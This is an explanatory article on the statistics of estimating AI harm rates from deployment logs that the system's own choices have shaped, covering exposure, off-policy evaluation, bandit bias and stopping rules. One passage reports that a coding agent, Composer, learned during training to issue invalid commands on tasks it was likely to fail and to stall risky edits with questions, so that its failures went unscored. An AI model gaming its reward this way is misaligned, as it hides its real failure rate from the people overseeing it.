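# Estimating AI harm rates from deployment data that the system's own choices have shaped

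## What a harm rate measures and how a system shapes its own record

A harm rate is the number of harmful outcomes divided by a stated number of opportunities for harm. Companies, regulators and researchers estimate harm rates for artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use, such as chatbots, coding agents and driverless cars, largely from the records these systems leave as they run. The systems' own choices shape those records, so they are not a random sample of what the systems could do. A chatbot declines some requests and hands others to a person. A coding agent runs one command rather than another and gives up on some tasks halfway. The records don't show how the avoided work would have gone, so an analyst can count every recorded harm correctly and still badly misjudge how dangerous the system would be if it did more.

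The denominator of a harm rate, called exposure, needs as much care as the count of harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and estimates it separately from total harm. It finds exposure hard to estimate because outsiders rarely know how many people use a system or how many conversations take place. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that exposure is part of the question rather than a correction to add afterwards. A system with more users will produce more failures than an equally reliable rival. The denominator can be requests, answers, actions or miles, and each gives a different rate.

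### What a log holds

A deployment log has one row for each time the system acted. Each row records a situation, an action and an outcome. For example, a customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the assistant answers, and the customer either comes to harm or does not. A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation. The rule may involve chance, as in most chatbots, which can give different replies to the same request. The logging policy is the policy that was running when the system recorded the data.

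Chance in the system's choices lets an analyst ask how likely the recorded action was. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose that action, given the information available at the time. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, writes a complete row as $(H_t, A_t, b_t(A_t \mid H_t), Y_t)$, where $H_t$ is the history available just before step $t$, $A_t$ is the action, $b_t(A_t \mid H_t)$ is its propensity, and $Y_t$ is the later outcome.

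Real logs usually lack two things. The first is the outcome of every action the system did not take, which no row can contain, as Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. If the assistant answered the customer, nobody will learn what would have happened had it passed the question to a pharmacist. The second is the propensity. According to Athey and colleagues, technology firms do not routinely record it because calculating it takes a lot of computation when there are many possible items to show, and many algorithms draw an item without calculating its probability.

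### One assistant, three harm rates

Take an assistant that receives 10,000 requests, 8,000 of them easy and 2,000 hard. It answers 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and hands the rest to a person. Assume that a request handed to a person never ends in harm. The assistant's own answers cause harm in 0.5% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. The expected counts are these (a real month would scatter around them):

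| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests it receives | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests it answers | 7,200 | 200 | 7,400 |
| Harmful answers | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Harmful answers if it answered everything | 40 | 100 | 140 |

Dividing 46 harms by 7,400 answers gives a rate of 0.62% per answer, while dividing them by 10,000 requests gives 0.46% per request received. If the assistant answered every request, there would be 140 harms, a rate of 1.4%. All three figures are correct, though the largest is about three times the smallest. The assistant's harm rate for each type of request, easy or hard, is the same in all three calculations. The 1.4% figure is higher than the 0.62% figure because hard requests make up 20% of those received but under 3% of those answered.

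Researchers who study systems that may decline to answer have standard names for two of these quantities. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the probability that the system answers, and selective risk as the expected loss when it does. Here coverage is 74% and selective risk is 0.62%. Their product, 0.46%, equals the harm rate per request only because hand-offs add no harm. If the people who took over the other 2,600 requests caused harm in 1% of them, the rate per request would rise to 0.72%, while the rate per answer would remain 0.62%.

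Quoting only the rate per answer is risky for a different reason. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) observes that an abstention is neither right nor wrong, and a score over the answered questions doesn't show how much coverage is lost to abstentions. If the assistant declined all hard requests, its rate per answer would fall from 0.62% to 0.5% even though none of its answers had improved. The same arithmetic applies to agents. *READY or Not* (2026) treats business agents that either accept a case or escalate it to a person as the same kind of selective system.

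The gap can be large. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that a small language model answered 7.31% of 1,218 test prompts incorrectly. Of the 975 answers in which it was most confident, about 80% of the total, 25 were wrong, or 2.56%. By subtraction, the remaining 243 answers contained about 64 errors, a rate of 26%. Both the 7.31% and the 2.56% are known because the test set has a correct answer for every prompt. If the model had passed those 243 prompts to a person in live use, its log would have shown only the 2.56% rate.

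### Three estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity that researchers are trying to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers define it before they collect data, and that they name the population, treatment, comparator, outcome and any conditioning variables. An analyst who defines it after seeing the results can pick whichever version looks best, and an operator here could choose among 0.46%, 0.62% and 1.4%.

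One formula covers all the rates per request. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ as

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\, Y(a)\Big].$$

Here $X$ is the situation, $\pi(a \mid X)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in that situation, and $Y(a)$ is the outcome that action would produce. The formula weights each action's outcome by how often the policy would take that action, then averages over situations. If $Y$ equals 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, $V(\pi)$ is the harm rate per request. The estimands differ in which policy they evaluate.

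Harm under the system as deployed is measured under the logging policy, including its hand-offs. For the assistant, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 0.1 × 5% = 0.46%. A plain count gives this rate if someone observed every outcome and fixed the counting period in advance. An operator who wants to know how many customers the service hurt last month needs nothing more. But if the policy changed during the month, the count reflects the mixture of policies that ran, not the one running at the end. Whitehouse and colleagues treat harm under that final policy as a separate target with its own estimators.

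The harm of one fixed action or version is the harm rate that would result if the system always did the same thing. For the action "answer" it is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. An operator who plans to remove the human backstop needs this number, but a plain count from the log gives 0.62%, which is the harm rate of answering only the requests that the policy let through. A count can still give the right rate for hard requests, 10 harms in 200 answers or 5%, as long as the assistant picked which hard requests to answer without regard to their risk. If it picked the safest tenth, the 5% would be wrong for hard requests in general.

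Before changing the rule, an operator wants to know the harm rate under the new policy. Suppose the proposed policy, called the target policy, is to answer every easy request and half of the hard ones. Its harm rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 0.5 × 5% = 0.9%. Nobody has run this policy, so its harm rate can't be measured by counting. Statisticians call the task off-policy evaluation, and *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes it as estimating a target policy's value from data that a different policy produced, without putting the target policy into use.

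The log can help only under positivity, the condition that every action the target policy might take had a propensity above zero. The assistant answered hard requests with propensity 0.1, so its log holds 200 examples, and reweighting them can recover both the 0.9% and the 1.4%. If it had answered no hard requests, a log ten times as long would give no more information about the harm from answering them.

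### Where the system's choices enter

A system and the people who run it can shape its record by influencing which cases it handles and which actions it takes, when data collection stops, which result someone reports, and which outcomes anyone observes.

Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, is a commercial parallel to the hand-off example's choice of cases, because it shows a suggestion only when its model is confident enough. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple scoring rule that gives 0.75 points for a suggestion the user accepts, subtracts 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gives zero for showing nothing. A model that maximises this score makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Their new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both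 figures are relative changes on the same traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer that they rejected. That benefits programmers, but the accept rate alone would suggest a much bigger improvement in what the model can do.

When data collection stops also affects the record. A team might halt a trial after the first serious harm, or release a new version on the day its running harm rate dips below a target. An agent that abandons a task when it meets trouble similarly cuts its own record short. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate the effects of sampling, stopping and choosing which option to study once the data are in. A vendor makes the last kind of choice when it tests ten versions and publishes the harm rate of the one with the fewest harms. A companion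 paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), adds "rewinding", where the analyst goes back to an earlier moment in the data, such as when the running average peaked.

A harm rate also depends on which outcomes reach the record. Operators decide which events to log and how to define them, and Lin and colleagues note that differences in those decisions can look like differences in performance. Sometimes the system's own behaviour determines what is recorded. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training a coding agent, Composer, on its users' reactions. The training process at first discarded any example with an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. The team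 fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The share of edits fell until the team changed the reward. In both cases, a failure rate computed from the scored examples would have made the agent look better than it was.

### Fixed rules and rules that learn

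The assistant in the running example follows a fixed rule, so it answers the 2,000th hard request with the same 10% probability as the first, whatever happened in between. Its log does not reflect the true mix of requests, but it contains a fair sample of each type. Estimation is harder under adaptive data collection, in which earlier outcomes influence what the system tries or observes next. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, count an experiment as adaptive if how it assigns actions, or when it stops, depends on the data so far. Suppose the assistant cut its answer rate on hard requests from 10% to 2% after its first harmful answer to one. An early harm would then leave few hard answers in the log and a late harm would leave many, so the sample size would depend on the harm it is used to measure.

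Some commercial systems adapt in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each request to a faster or slower model and was continuously trained on signals such as measured correctness and users switching models. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. At that pace, a month's log would contain data from more than 140 policies, each shaped partly by earlier outcomes.

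The simplest mathematical model of such a system is the bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and shifts towards those that have done well. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts, so each option is called an arm. An arm can be an action, a response style or a model version. At every step the algorithm uses the data so far to set a probability for each arm, draws one arm according to those probabilities, and records that arm's outcome but not what the other arms would have produced.

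Suppose versions A and B of an assistant both cause harm in exactly 1% of requests. An algorithm splits the first 200 requests evenly, then sends 90% of the rest to whichever version has the better record. By chance, A causes two harms in its first 100 requests and B causes none. Of the next 9,800 requests, B receives about 8,820 and A about 980, so chance has determined how much data is collected on A. The estimand, A's true harm rate, is still 1%, but the simple average of A's results is now a biased estimate of it. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in a medical trial that gathers more data on treatments with early promise, and prove that the average effect observed in the trial understates each treatment's true effect.

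A contextual bandit also observes the situation before choosing, much as the assistant observes whether a request is hard. Advertisers, online shops and clinical researchers already use such algorithms, and Whitehouse and colleagues note that they typically become less and less likely to choose inferior options as a run goes on. This complicates harm estimation, because the propensities shrink for exactly the actions that look dangerous. A bandit model also assumes that choosing an arm doesn't affect later situations, whereas a coding agent that deletes a file has to work without it from then on. Bibaut and Kallus cover that case with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can alter the next situation.

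## Which way the simple average errs

The simple average for a version of an assistant is the number of harms it caused divided by the number of requests it handled. In the earlier example, versions A and B both cause harm in 1% of requests, but A had two early harms and B had none, so the algorithm sent most later requests to B. If both then perform at exactly their true rate, A ends with 11.8 harms in 1,080 requests, or 1.09%, and B with 88.2 in 8,920, or 0.99%. A's average is 0.09 percentage points too high and B's is only 0.01 points too low, because B handled many more later requests, which diluted its early results more. Either version could have had the bad start, so each one's average is too high in expectation.

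### The theorem and its two conditions

Nie and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under any selection rule that meets two conditions. They measure success rather than harm, so in their paper a high average is good. The first condition, "Exploit", compares two histories that differ only in one arm's results, with the same number of samples from that arm. If the rule would pick the arm when its average is lower, it must also pick it when its average is higher. The second condition, "Independence of Irrelevant Options", requires that when the rule doesn't pick an arm, that arm's results have no influence on which of the other arms it picks.

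Let $\mu_k$ be the true mean of arm $k$ and $\bar{X}_T^{(k)}$ its average after $T$ rounds. Under the two conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{X}_T^{(k)}\big] \le \mu_k \quad \text{for every arm } k \text{ and every fixed } T.$$

The two sides are equal only if the number of times the rule samples arm $k$ doesn't depend on that arm's own results. With only two arms, Exploit is enough.

Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. The greedy rule always picks the arm with the best average so far, and ε-greedy does the same except for a small share of random picks. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a margin for uncertainty to each average, which favours arms with few samples. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) treats the downward direction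 as settled and calculates the size of the bias under UCB-type algorithms.

The theorem applies to harm if we count a request as a success when it causes no harm. An average that understates the success rate then overstates the harm rate. So if a system uses versions less once they have looked harmful, the simple average will, in expectation, overstate the harm rate of every version, including the one the system ends up using most.

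The theorem describes the average over many possible runs, so a single log can err in either direction. Nie and colleagues ran each of four algorithms 10,000 times on five arms, with 100 rounds per run. Depending on the algorithm, at least three of the five sample averages fell below their true means in 59% to 74% of runs, compared with 50% if the sample sizes had been fixed in advance.

A longer log corrects the error only if the algorithm keeps returning to the arm. In their companion paper, Shin and colleagues show that an arm's average converges to its true mean if the number of samples from it grows without limit. They also construct an algorithm that permanently drops an arm after one extreme first result. Under that algorithm, the probability that the average is badly wrong never falls below a fixed level, however long the run lasts.

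### Three requests and two versions

Nie and colleagues work out one very small case exactly. A rule tries version A on one request and version B on another, then gives a third request to whichever did better. If they tie, A gets it. With true success rates $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the biases of the two averages are

$$\text{bias}_A = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B, \qquad \text{bias}_B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_B(1-\mu_B)(1-\mu_A).$$

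Suppose both versions cause harm in 10% of requests, so both success rates are 0.9. The biases are then −0.0405 and −0.0045. In terms of harm, the expected estimates are 14.05% for A and 10.45% for B, although the truth is 10% for both. The four possible openings show where the errors come from:

| First two results | Probability | Who gets the third request | A's expected harm average | B's expected harm average |
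|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 81% | A | 5% | 0% |
| A harmful, B safe | 9% | B | 100% | 5% |
| A safe, B harmful | 9% | A | 5% | 100% |
| Both harmful | 1% | A | 55% | 100% |
| All cases, weighted | 100% | | 14.05% | 10.45% |

In the second row, A causes harm on its first request and never gets another, so its average stays at 100%. When A causes no harm on its first request, it always gets a second, which raises its average from 0% to an expected 5%.

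A's bias is nine times B's because of the rule for ties. When B's first result is safe, which happens 90% of the time, A's first result decides whether A gets another request. B's first result decides whether B gets another request only when A's was harmful, which happens 10% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude more generally that an arm's bias is large when its chance of being picked again depends strongly on its current average.

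### The bias as a covariance

Shin and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias. Let $\mu_k$ be the true harm rate of version $k$, $N_k$ the number of requests it handles before data collection ends, $S_k$ the number of harms among them, and $\hat\mu_k = S_k/N_k$ the simple average.

The derivation starts from the fact that the system decides whether to use version $k$ on the next request before anyone sees the outcome. Whatever happened earlier, the expected harm on that request is $\mu_k$. Each request that version $k$ handles therefore adds zero, on average, to the difference $S_k - \mu_k N_k$. Adding up all the requests gives

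$$\mathbb{E}[S_k] = \mu_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k],$$

provided the expected count is finite. This extends to several arms a classical result called Wald's identity. It holds even if the system shifts traffic or stops in response to earlier harms, as long as it can't see into the future.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together (positive) or whether one tends to be high when the other is low (negative). Since $S_k = \hat\mu_k N_k$,

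$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k N_k] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k]\,\mathbb{E}[N_k] = \big(\mu_k - \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k]\big)\,\mathbb{E}[N_k],$$

and dividing by the expected count gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k, N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}.$$

In the three-request case, version A on average handles 1.91 requests and causes 0.191 harms. The covariance is 0.191 − 0.1405 × 1.91 = −0.0774. Dividing by 1.91 and changing the sign gives 0.0405, the same bias as before.

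An uneven split of traffic does not by itself bias the average. If an operator sends 98% of requests to B and 2% to A whatever happens, A's average will be noisy but unbiased, because the number of requests A receives doesn't depend on its results. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, similarly attribute bias in clinical trials to correlation between the estimate and features of the trial that depend on the incoming data, such as its final size.

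### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Shin and colleagues call the title *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". The paper's theorem covers only adaptive sampling, when the analyst has chosen the arm and the end date in advance. In practice, a team may end a trial because of its results and then report on the version that did best. The reported success rate could well be too high, but someone who had read only the title might assume it was, if anything, too low.

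Their own theorem covers sampling, stopping and choosing together. In the reported average, each outcome of version $k$ has a weight of $1/N_k$ if the analyst reports on version $k$, and zero otherwise. Now change one outcome from safe to harmful and keep everything else that could happen the same. If that change can only raise the weight or leave it alone, the reported harm rate is too high on average. If it can only lower the weight or leave it alone, the rate is too low. Applied to common practices, one at a time, the rule gives these directions:

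| Practice | What a harmful outcome does | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: send less traffic to versions that looked harmful | Shrinks the count, so it weighs more | Too high |
| Stopping: end the trial at the first harm | Shrinks the count, so it weighs more | Too high |
| Stopping: end the trial when the running harm rate falls below a target | Prolongs the trial, so it weighs less | Too low |
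| Choosing: report the version with the cleanest record | Makes that version less likely to be the one reported | Too low |
| Choosing: report the version with the worst record | Makes that version more likely to be the one reported | Too high |

**Stopping at the first incident.** Suppose a team runs an assistant until it first causes harm and then divides one by the number of requests. If the true rate is $p$ and requests are independent, Shin and colleagues' formula for the expected estimate is

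$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

If a trial stops at the first harm and the true rate is 1%, the expected estimate is 4.65%. The first harm comes after 100 requests on average, but about one trial in ten ends within the first ten requests and reports a rate of 10% or more. Long trials can't offset these high estimates, because no estimate can fall below zero. The relative error is larger for rarer harms. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected estimate is about 9.2 in 10,000. Drug regulators warn of the same effect when trials stop early because a treatment seems to work. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, attributes the bias to trials being "stopped preferentially when extreme data have been observed".

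The direction of the error can depend on how a trial ended. In *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) study trials that stop either when the average crosses an upper line or at a preset limit. The average is too high in trials that crossed the line and too low in trials that reached the limit. If the line is the harm rate at which a version is halted, versions that were never halted look safer than they are.

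For example, a trial might stop at the first harm or after 100 requests, whichever comes first. If the true harm rate is 1%, about 63% of trials end in a harm, and their estimates average 7.0%. The other 37% reach the limit without a harm, so their estimate is 0%. The average over all trials is 4.4%, which is still well above the true rate.

**Choosing the cleanest record.** Suppose a vendor tests ten versions on 100 requests each, and every version has a true harm rate of 1%. There is a 99% chance that at least one version causes no harm in its test, so the vendor can almost always advertise a perfect record. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It seems to contradict Nie and colleagues' theorem that adaptive data make success rates look too low. Nie and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing out that the best-looking version differs from run to run. Version A's measured harm rate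 can be too high on average across all possible runs, yet too low on average in the runs where A looks best.

Both errors appear in sequential halving, a common procedure that tests all the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats until one remains. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas prove that under this procedure each version's harm average is too high when all runs are counted. The average is too low in the runs where that version wins and too high in the runs where it loses. A report that compares the winner with the versions it beat will therefore tend to exaggerate how much safer the winner is.

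When sampling, stopping and choosing all respond to the data, the direction of the error depends on the details. Shin and colleagues studied lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm. It samples promising arms more often, stops when one arm has a set multiple of all the other arms' samples combined, and reports that arm. They proved that the reported arm's average success rate is always biased upward, so its estimated harm rate is biased downward. A better result makes an arm more likely to be reported, and to be reported after fewer samples, and both effects give that result more weight. They left open whether the same is true of other algorithms for finding the best arm.

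Cutting off a finished run's data at the day its harm rate was lowest also understates harm. Wald's identity does not apply here because it requires a stopping rule that uses only information available at the time.

### When the system optimises engagement

The sampling rule in the table assumes that the system reacts to harm. Many commercial systems react to something else, such as whether users keep talking. The covariance identity still applies to the harm average, but the sign of the covariance now depends on how harm relates to engagement. The following is a deduction from the identity, not a result Shin and colleagues report.

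Suppose that, within a single version, the conversations that hold users longest are also the most likely to harm them. If a version starts with unusually engaging conversations, its early harm average will tend to be high. The algorithm then sends it more traffic, and the average falls back towards the true rate. A version that starts with dull, harmless conversations gets little traffic, so its harm average stays too low. The covariance between the harm average and the count is therefore positive, and the simple average understates harm.

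The three-request rule can put a number on this. Let half of each version's conversations be engaging, with harm in 15% of the engaging ones and 5% of the others, so the true harm rate is 10%. The rule gives the third conversation to the version with the more engaging first one, and to A if they tie. A's expected harm average is then

$$0.5 \times 12.5\% + 0.25 \times 7.5\% + 0.25 \times 5\% = 9.4\%.$$

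The three terms cover an engaging start for A, a dull start for both, and a dull start for A alone. B's expected average is also 9.4%. If harm instead drove users away, with harm rates of 15% in dull conversations and 5% in engaging ones, both expected averages would be 10.6%, and the simple average would again err in the original direction.

The simple average is biased only if harm and engagement are linked within a version. If version A is both more engaging and more harmful than B, but within each version engaging and dull conversations are equally harmful, the harm averages of A and B are unbiased. An operator can check for such a link by comparing the harm rates of engaging and dull conversations that the same version handled.

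The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has warned about the same kind of spillover. In guidance quoted by Robertson and colleagues, it says that bias can extend to "any endpoint correlated with the primary endpoint", meaning any outcome that moves with the one the trial adapts to. Adapting to a benefit can also leave too little data on harm. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped about halfway because the treatment appeared to reduce bleeding in the skull. The trial didn't detect an increased risk of sepsis that a later evidence synthesis found.

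### Two simple remedies

By Wald's identity, expected harms divided by expected requests equals the true rate, even when the average of the individual ratios does not. An analyst with records from many deployments of the same version should therefore divide total harms by total requests. Suppose two deployments each ran until their first harm, one for 10 requests and the other for 190. Their separate rates are 10% and 0.53%, which average 5.3%. Pooling the records gives 2 harms in 200 requests, or 1%.

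The pool has to include the deployments that ended without harm. For the trials that stop at the first harm or after 100 requests, pooling all of them gives 0.634 expected harms per 63.4 expected requests, or exactly 1%. Pooling only the trials that ended in a harm gives 2.4%, and pooling only the others gives zero.

Medical researchers have argued over the equivalent choice of whether to leave trials that stopped early out of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, found that excluding trials that stopped early for benefit made treatments look less effective than they were, and that including every trial removed this bias. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* reports Schou and Marschner's estimate that trials which could have stopped early but ran to completion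 understate the effect by roughly 10–20%, if they are adequately sized and have one check at the halfway point. Robertson and colleagues cite other researchers who think that including early-stopped trials without adjustment can bias the result. Wald's identity is a reason to include them, provided that each trial counts in proportion to its size.

Pooling works less well if the true harm rate varies between deployments. Suppose half of an operator's deployments have a harm rate of 1% and half have 0.1%, and each runs until its first harm. The riskier ones last 100 requests on average and the safer ones 1,000, so the pooled rate is 2 harms per 1,100 requests, or 0.18%. That is correct for the requests the system handled, but the average rate across deployments is 0.55%. The pooled rate is lower because riskier deployments stop sooner and contribute fewer requests. Pooling also can't help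 someone with a single log. Nie and colleagues' correction can work on a single run, but it requires knowing the selection rule and adding randomness to the choices.

**Leave out the final harm.** If a team decides in advance to stop at the $r$-th harm, with $r$ at least 2, it can correct a single run. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that if the $r$-th harm comes on request $N$, the estimate

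$$\hat p = \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

is unbiased. The last request is harmful by design, so it says nothing about how common harm is, and the formula removes it from both the harms and the requests. The proof takes one line. The probability that the $r$-th harm falls on request $n$ is $\binom{n-1}{r-1}p^r(1-p)^{n-r}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \sum_{n \ge r} \frac{r-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{r-1}p^r(1-p)^{n-r} = p\sum_{n \ge r}\binom{n-2}{r-2}p^{r-1}(1-p)^{n-r} = p.$$

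The final sum equals 1 because it adds up the probabilities of every request on which harm number $r-1$ could fall.

If the true rate is 1%, a team that stops at the second harm and reports $2/N$ will get 1.93% on average, while $1/(N-1)$ averages 1%. For rare harms, stopping at the $r$-th harm and reporting $r/N$ gives an average of about $r/(r-1)$ times the true rate, so the error shrinks as $r$ grows. A team that stops at the tenth harm gets an estimate about 11% too high on average.

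The formula assumes a constant harm rate, independent requests and a trial that runs until the $r$-th harm. Its estimate is imprecise when $r$ is small. If the second harm comes on request 150, the corrected estimate is 0.67%, and Haldane's approximate variance implies a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. When $r = 1$, the formula gives zero for any $N$ above 1, so a team that stops at its first incident has to pool its record with others.

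## How large the error is and what it does to confidence intervals

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, where the standard error is the typical size of the average's chance error. The interval works if the average is roughly normally distributed around the true rate. Adaptive data can shift the centre of that distribution and change its shape. A larger sample may not help, because the interval narrows as the data grow. The effect of bias on coverage depends on the standardised bias, which is the bias divided by the standard error. For a normally distributed average, a 95% interval covers the true rate 94.5% of the time when the bias is 0.2 standard errors, and 83% of the time when it is one standard error.

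### Stable and unstable algorithms

Whether these problems fade in a long run depends largely on whether the algorithm is stable. Under a stable algorithm, the ratio of the number of requests each version receives to a predictable figure approaches one as the run grows. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lai and Wei (1982), among others, with showing that the usual estimates approach a normal distribution under conditions of this kind.

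A simple product trial can be unstable. Suppose a team pilots two versions on $n$ requests each, drops the one with more harms, and runs the other for much longer. If both have the same true harm rate, each has a 50% chance of being dropped. Each version therefore ends up with either $n$ requests or far more, and a longer pilot doesn't make it easier to predict which.

Let $Z$ be the error in one version's harm average, measured in standard errors. For a dropped version, $Z$ comes from the pilot alone. For a version the team kept, the later data swamp the pilot. With a large pilot,

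$$P(Z > 1.645) = \Big(0.05 - \tfrac{0.05^2}{2}\Big) + \tfrac{0.05}{2} = 7.4\%, \qquad P(Z < -1.645) = \tfrac{0.05^2}{2} + \tfrac{0.05}{2} = 2.6\%.$$

The first part of each sum covers the runs in which the team drops the version, and the second part covers the runs in which the team keeps it. A normal distribution would put 5% on each side. The figures don't depend on $n$, so a test for excessive harm would raise a false alarm 7.4% of the time whether the pilot had a thousand requests or a million.

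The errors on the two sides happen to cancel here, so a two-sided interval keeps its stated coverage, but this is not always true. Suppose the team pilots ten equally harmful versions and drops only the worst. The dropped version's 95% interval lies entirely above its true harm rate whenever at least one of the ten pilot estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has a probability of $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%. Averaged over all ten versions, the intervals miss 6.7% of the time instead of 5%.

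This team's algorithm is a batched bandit, meaning that it changes its allocation only between groups of requests. Praharaj and colleagues cite *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) among the papers showing that standard estimates are not generally normally distributed after adaptive sampling. The problem can also arise without batches. Wang and colleagues list Thompson sampling and ε-greedy as unstable and UCB as stable. In the pilot example, the instability comes from the tie between the two versions. If one version were clearly safer, a long enough pilot would nearly always pick it, and the counts would become predictable.

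### The size of the bias under UCB1

Even a stable algorithm can leave a noticeable bias. UCB1, the standard upper confidence bound algorithm, uses the version with the highest score, which is its success rate so far plus a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the number of requests so far and $n$ is the number that version has handled. A version that does badly by chance gets less traffic, but its margin stays large while the others' margins shrink, so the algorithm eventually tries it again.

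Wang and colleagues show that the bias of such algorithms depends on what they call the effective exploration rate,

$$\Gamma = -2n^{3/2}\,\frac{\partial I/\partial n}{\partial I/\partial x},$$

where $I$ is the score and $x$ the version's average. The ratio compares how strongly the score responds to the count and to the average. If outcomes have a standard deviation of one and a version's average is one standard error too high, its count has to rise by a fraction of about $2/\Gamma$ to bring its score back down. A high $\Gamma$ therefore means that luck has little influence on traffic. For UCB1, $\Gamma = \sqrt{2\ln T}$ after $T$ requests.

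For a long run, the standardised bias of version $a$'s success average is approximately

$$-\,\frac{2\,c_a\,\sigma_a}{\Gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of a single outcome. The factor $c_a$ is 1 for an inferior version and $1 - 1/m$ for one of $m$ versions tied for best. The usual test statistic, which divides by a standard error based on the number of requests the version actually received, has half this bias, because it gives less weight to runs in which that number was small.

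The standardised bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of requests. UCB1's exploration rate rises from 3.7 after a thousand requests to 6.4 after a billion, so a millionfold increase in data removes only 42% of the bias.

A single best version has almost none of this bias. It gets nearly all the traffic regardless of its early results, so its request count hardly varies, and the expected value of its test statistic shrinks at least as fast as $\Gamma/T$. Versions tied for best keep taking traffic from one another, so their counts vary more. If outcomes are equally variable across versions, inferior versions have the largest standardised bias. They also have the least data. Suppose two versions cause harm in 10% of requests and a third in 15%. Over a million requests, UCB1 sends about 8,400 to the third version. The formula implies that its average overstates harm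 by about 0.05 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 0.39 points.

Simulations of UCB1 show the same slow convergence. The algorithm is stable in the limit but still far from it after 100,000 rounds. Chen and Lu (2025), in *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data*, ran it 100,000 times on two identical arms, with 100,000 rounds per run and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of one. The standardised averages were visibly further from the standard normal curve than those of an ordinary sample of that size. Their conjectured bias formula gives 0.21 standard errors in this case, and the theorem Wang and colleagues later proved has the same leading term. The theory also implies that each arm's count varies by about 15,000 around its expected 50,000.

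### One-sided tests and the cost of less bias

The bias matters most when a decision depends on errors in one direction. Wang and colleagues consider three tied arms with normally distributed outcomes and a standard deviation of 0.99. After 1,000 rounds of UCB1, a test with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly declares an arm worse than its true value 6.8% of the time, according to the leading terms of their formula. The test in the other direction errs about 3.2% of the time. For harm, this means more false alarms and fewer false assurances of safety than the nominal rate implies.

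Ten times as much data barely reduces the error. After 10,000 rounds, the false-alarm rate is still 32% above its nominal level. The relative error is larger for stricter tests. At a nominal 1%, the false-alarm rate after 1,000 rounds is 47% too high. These figures assume an unusually variable outcome. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the distortion would be about half as large if the formula carries over. Wang and colleagues proved it only for normal outcomes.

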